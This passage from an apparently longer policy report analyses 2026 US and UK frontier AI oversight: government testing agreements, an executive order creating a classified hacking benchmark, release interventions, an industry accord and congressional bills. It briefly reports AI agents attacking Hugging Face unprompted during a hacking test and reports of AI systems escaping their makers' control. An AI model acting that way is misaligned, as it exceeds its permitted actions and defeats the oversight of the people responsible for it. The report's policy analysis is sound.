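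On 5 May CAISI, the US government's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Government testing therefore began long before Mythos, but in May it expanded to more companies and gained political support. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

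Under the agreements, officials can test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and experts from several agencies can take part. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations but not their findings. The government therefore had its own source of evidence, but the total doesn't establish whether that evidence changed anybody's mind. NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of the agreements, so some results may have led companies to fix their models, but its announcement gives no example.

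### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. He postponed it, saying he did not want to do anything that could impede the US lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The May draft asked for 90 days of government access to the most capable models, and Tom's Hardware reports that an even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reduced the period to 30 days and made it voluntary. It works as follows:

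1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of advanced hacking skills. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides after consulting other officials.
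3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. It resembles an if-then commitment with a precise condition but a weak consequence. Reaching the threshold triggers an offer of access, but the order doesn't require a developer to fix anything or delay a release if the government finds a problem.

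Thirty days is about 21 working days, just above the 20 that Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum for outside testers. Ninety days is about 64, which would have left time to design new tests and repeat failed ones. The order allows "up to" 30 days, so a company could offer only a week.

The clearest enforceable measure issued after the order is CISA's binding directive of 10 June, which sets out how civilian government agencies should prioritise software flaws. CISA linked the directive to AI's ability to find and exploit flaws faster. The directive is close to the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

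Tom's Hardware attributes the order partly to Mythos. This is reasonable, because the timing fits and the order concerns the kind of skill that Mythos had shown. The break-ins by AI agents can't explain the order, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose their parts in them until July. But the attribution to Mythos rests on timing and press reports, and the order itself says only that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

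### How voluntary the review was

Within weeks the government had intervened in the release of two models. One was Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Accounts of that intervention differ. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, says the federal government banned foreigners from using the model, while the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the government ordered it shut down. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

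The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in effect set up an involuntary system of preapproval, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary in name only. Just Security, a law and policy forum, had pointed out that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without statutory authority, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But a company may choose to limit a release rather than fight the government in court, so informal pressure can work without that authority.

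These interventions look like the strongest evidence that capability findings changed what the government did, but they are also the hardest to evaluate. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the action against Fable to security fears, and the Atlantic Council complains that the public has never seen the criteria. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a test result, a company's warning or a political quarrel was decisive. A political quarrel is a real possibility, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk before Mythos appeared, and the company was suing to overturn the label. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in early access against companies in conflict with the administration.

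### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish the finished framework. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

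Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. While the government reviews a model, the model must be stored securely, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

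That advice makes the test more accurate, because the government tests roughly what customers will get. But the test does not examine internal use before release, so it would not have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. The framework also excludes open models, although an early check would be more useful for them, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one.

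The vague definition is also a problem for companies. One source told Axios, in a *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting, that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". A large developer that helped revise the draft can probably guess what the government means, but smaller developers were not invited to the briefings. Critics quoted in Fortune (Nolan, 2026) warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

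### Who checks a secret test

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, no qualified outsider would be able to notice. This criticism is slightly too strong, since the order has three agencies develop the benchmark. But the NSA director still makes the final decision, and the order doesn't provide for an outside check.

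There are good reasons to classify a hacking test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes much of the order but acknowledges that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the government has knowledge of threats and access to classified systems that companies lack, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. Secrecy also has a scientific advantage, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

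These reasons justify hiding the questions, but not everything else. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some of the developers' staff may lack the clearance to learn how their model scored. AISI has shown that partial disclosure is possible by publishing an account of the Mythos test that let readers judge what the result meant without learning how to attack anyone.

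The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, though, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already gives them contracts. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. That would be easier, because NIST could explain why a hospital or bank qualifies for early access without revealing any hacking technique.

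### Why hacking tests had more influence

The June order's benchmark covers only hacking. Companies had worried about the results of biology tests for longer, and those results had led Anthropic to add safeguards in May 2025, but no comparable federal review of models' biological skills followed.

One explanation is that hacking results are easier to verify. A browser's maker can usually confirm quickly whether a reported flaw exists. By contrast, the 2025 laboratory trial could not settle how much models help novices, and a sceptical official could attribute most findings on loss of control to the tests' staged set-ups.

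The government could also act on hacking immediately, because it owns vulnerable computers and has agencies whose job is to protect them. Early access to a model helps defenders directly. A bank can use the model to search its own software for flaws, but early access to a model with expertise in virology doesn't let a hospital protect itself from a new virus. AI companies benefit too, because the trusted partners who get early access are potential customers.

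Politics probably contributed. Trump's order presents AI security as part of an "America First cybersecurity effort" and of competition with other countries, which his supporters could accept more easily than the creation of a general safety regulator. One administration's choices over a few months are not enough to determine whether the quality of the evidence or its political fit mattered more. But the same administration paid more attention to loss of control once there were real incidents, which suggests the kind of evidence made some difference.

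### The September accord

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies and another executive order. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The companies promised to set up strong internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, with teams to run them, and to work with independent outside auditors and establish an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding. In early December, after another meeting with the government, the companies promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the White House said they wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou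 inteligenci?* (2026). The committee will assess whether companies are keeping to the accord.

Incidents explain the accord better than test scores do. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. It also links a series of his policy changes to the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who had warned about the dangers of AI. News coverage and one person's protest may therefore have influenced the government as much as any technical finding.

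Officials presented the final August framework after the Hugging Face attack had become public, but sources told Axios that it contained no process for publicly reporting incidents. The published accounts of the accord mention no capability threshold and no test that a model must pass. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

Meanwhile, the government's own testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had become less visible. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. In April, the centre hired and dismissed a director within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Its budget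 is $10 million a year. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear that officials will soften findings the industry dislikes.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The testing centre's results may still be influencing officials in private, but legislators and researchers now have fewer of them to use or criticise.

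### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. The most developed proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released two days after Trump signed the June order. The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, disclose the results of their risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company that failed to comply could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

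The draft would also have established the federal testing centre in law and given it $300 million over three years, ten times its current annual budget. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, which critics considered the area of regulation that matters most for safety.

The draft was split into 11 bills to suit the committee system. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that those sent to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced with Scott Franklin, a Republican, on 23 July. The act sets heavier duties for larger developers, including independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules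 for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

The bill would license competing organisations to verify companies' safety work and let the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

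Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, but after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began reworking the bill. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

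These bills mostly follow the view that law should first produce the evidence. They require companies to test, disclose and submit to audits, but they don't set a score that blocks a release. The original draft came out before the July attack, so it cannot have been a response to it. Trahan's later additions on incidents and automated research fit the events of the autumn more closely. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Legislators may be responding to those voters at least as much as to evaluations, and voters worried about data centres may have been concerned about electricity bills.

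### Britain: more money, less leverage

Britain has a well-funded testing institute, AISI, but no frontier AI law. According to the Associated Press, AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart. AISI has also been more open than the American institute, and its account of Mythos gave governments everywhere a result they could use.

But AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not give AISI access to their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The American framework left it unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. That might partly explain the refusals, but no public evidence confirms it.

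A British law could make testing a condition for selling a model in Britain. Companies might then launch there later or not at all, a risk that an American law would not carry. Without such a law, a bigger budget lets AISI run better tests but does not guarantee it access to the newest models. The US centre has a small budget, but its government persuaded OpenAI to limit a release without passing a law.

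### Are evaluations a good political platform?

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that politicians like evaluations because they seem scientifically neutral, place little burden on companies, and are acceptable in principle to people who disagree about AI. Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, well before Mythos, and events in 2026 support this part of his argument. An administration that rejected regulation adopted testing, and Representative Sam Liccardo observed that large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing.

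Leicht also thinks this appeal is fragile, for four reasons. One is that the same donors often fund both the organisations that run evaluations and the groups that lobby governments to require them, which lets opponents portray the whole effort as self-interested. He thinks evaluators should stay out of the political debate and take their work from government institutes or other bodies with no stake in the industry. Under the accord, companies will instead hire their own auditors, which reduces evaluators' dependence on donors but makes them dependent on the companies they test.

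He also argues that companies benefit from publicizing frightening results about what a model can do, because these results attract journalists and advertise the product. Mythos fits this description. Its hacking skills alarmed governments and made Anthropic look like the leader in the field. But the alarm had some basis, since software makers found and fixed real flaws. Officials need independent tests to tell whether such a result is good evidence as well as good publicity.

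Leicht's third point is that people interpret the same result in opposite ways. If a model misbehaves when testers prompt it to, worried readers focus on the misbehaviour, while sceptics focus on the prompt. The July attack was a real incident, but it only partly settled this argument. No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which answers the usual objection about prompting. But the attack grew out of a hacking test with impossible tasks, so a sceptic could still blame the test conditions.

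His last warning is that governments and companies will learn to ignore evaluations if alarming results never affect a release. Events in 2026 at least partly contradict this, since the government limited GPT-5.6 and OpenAI later shelved a model after its own tests. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also argues that although the order rules out licences, it builds the measuring system that a mandatory regime would need.

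Leicht proposed that each evaluation lead to a clear public recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release, so that people could later check whether the warning was justified. In June, however, the US government restricted models without publishing a result or a recommendation. As a result, the public has no test to credit for the warning if Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 was dangerous, and nobody can trace the mistake to a faulty test and correct it if neither was.
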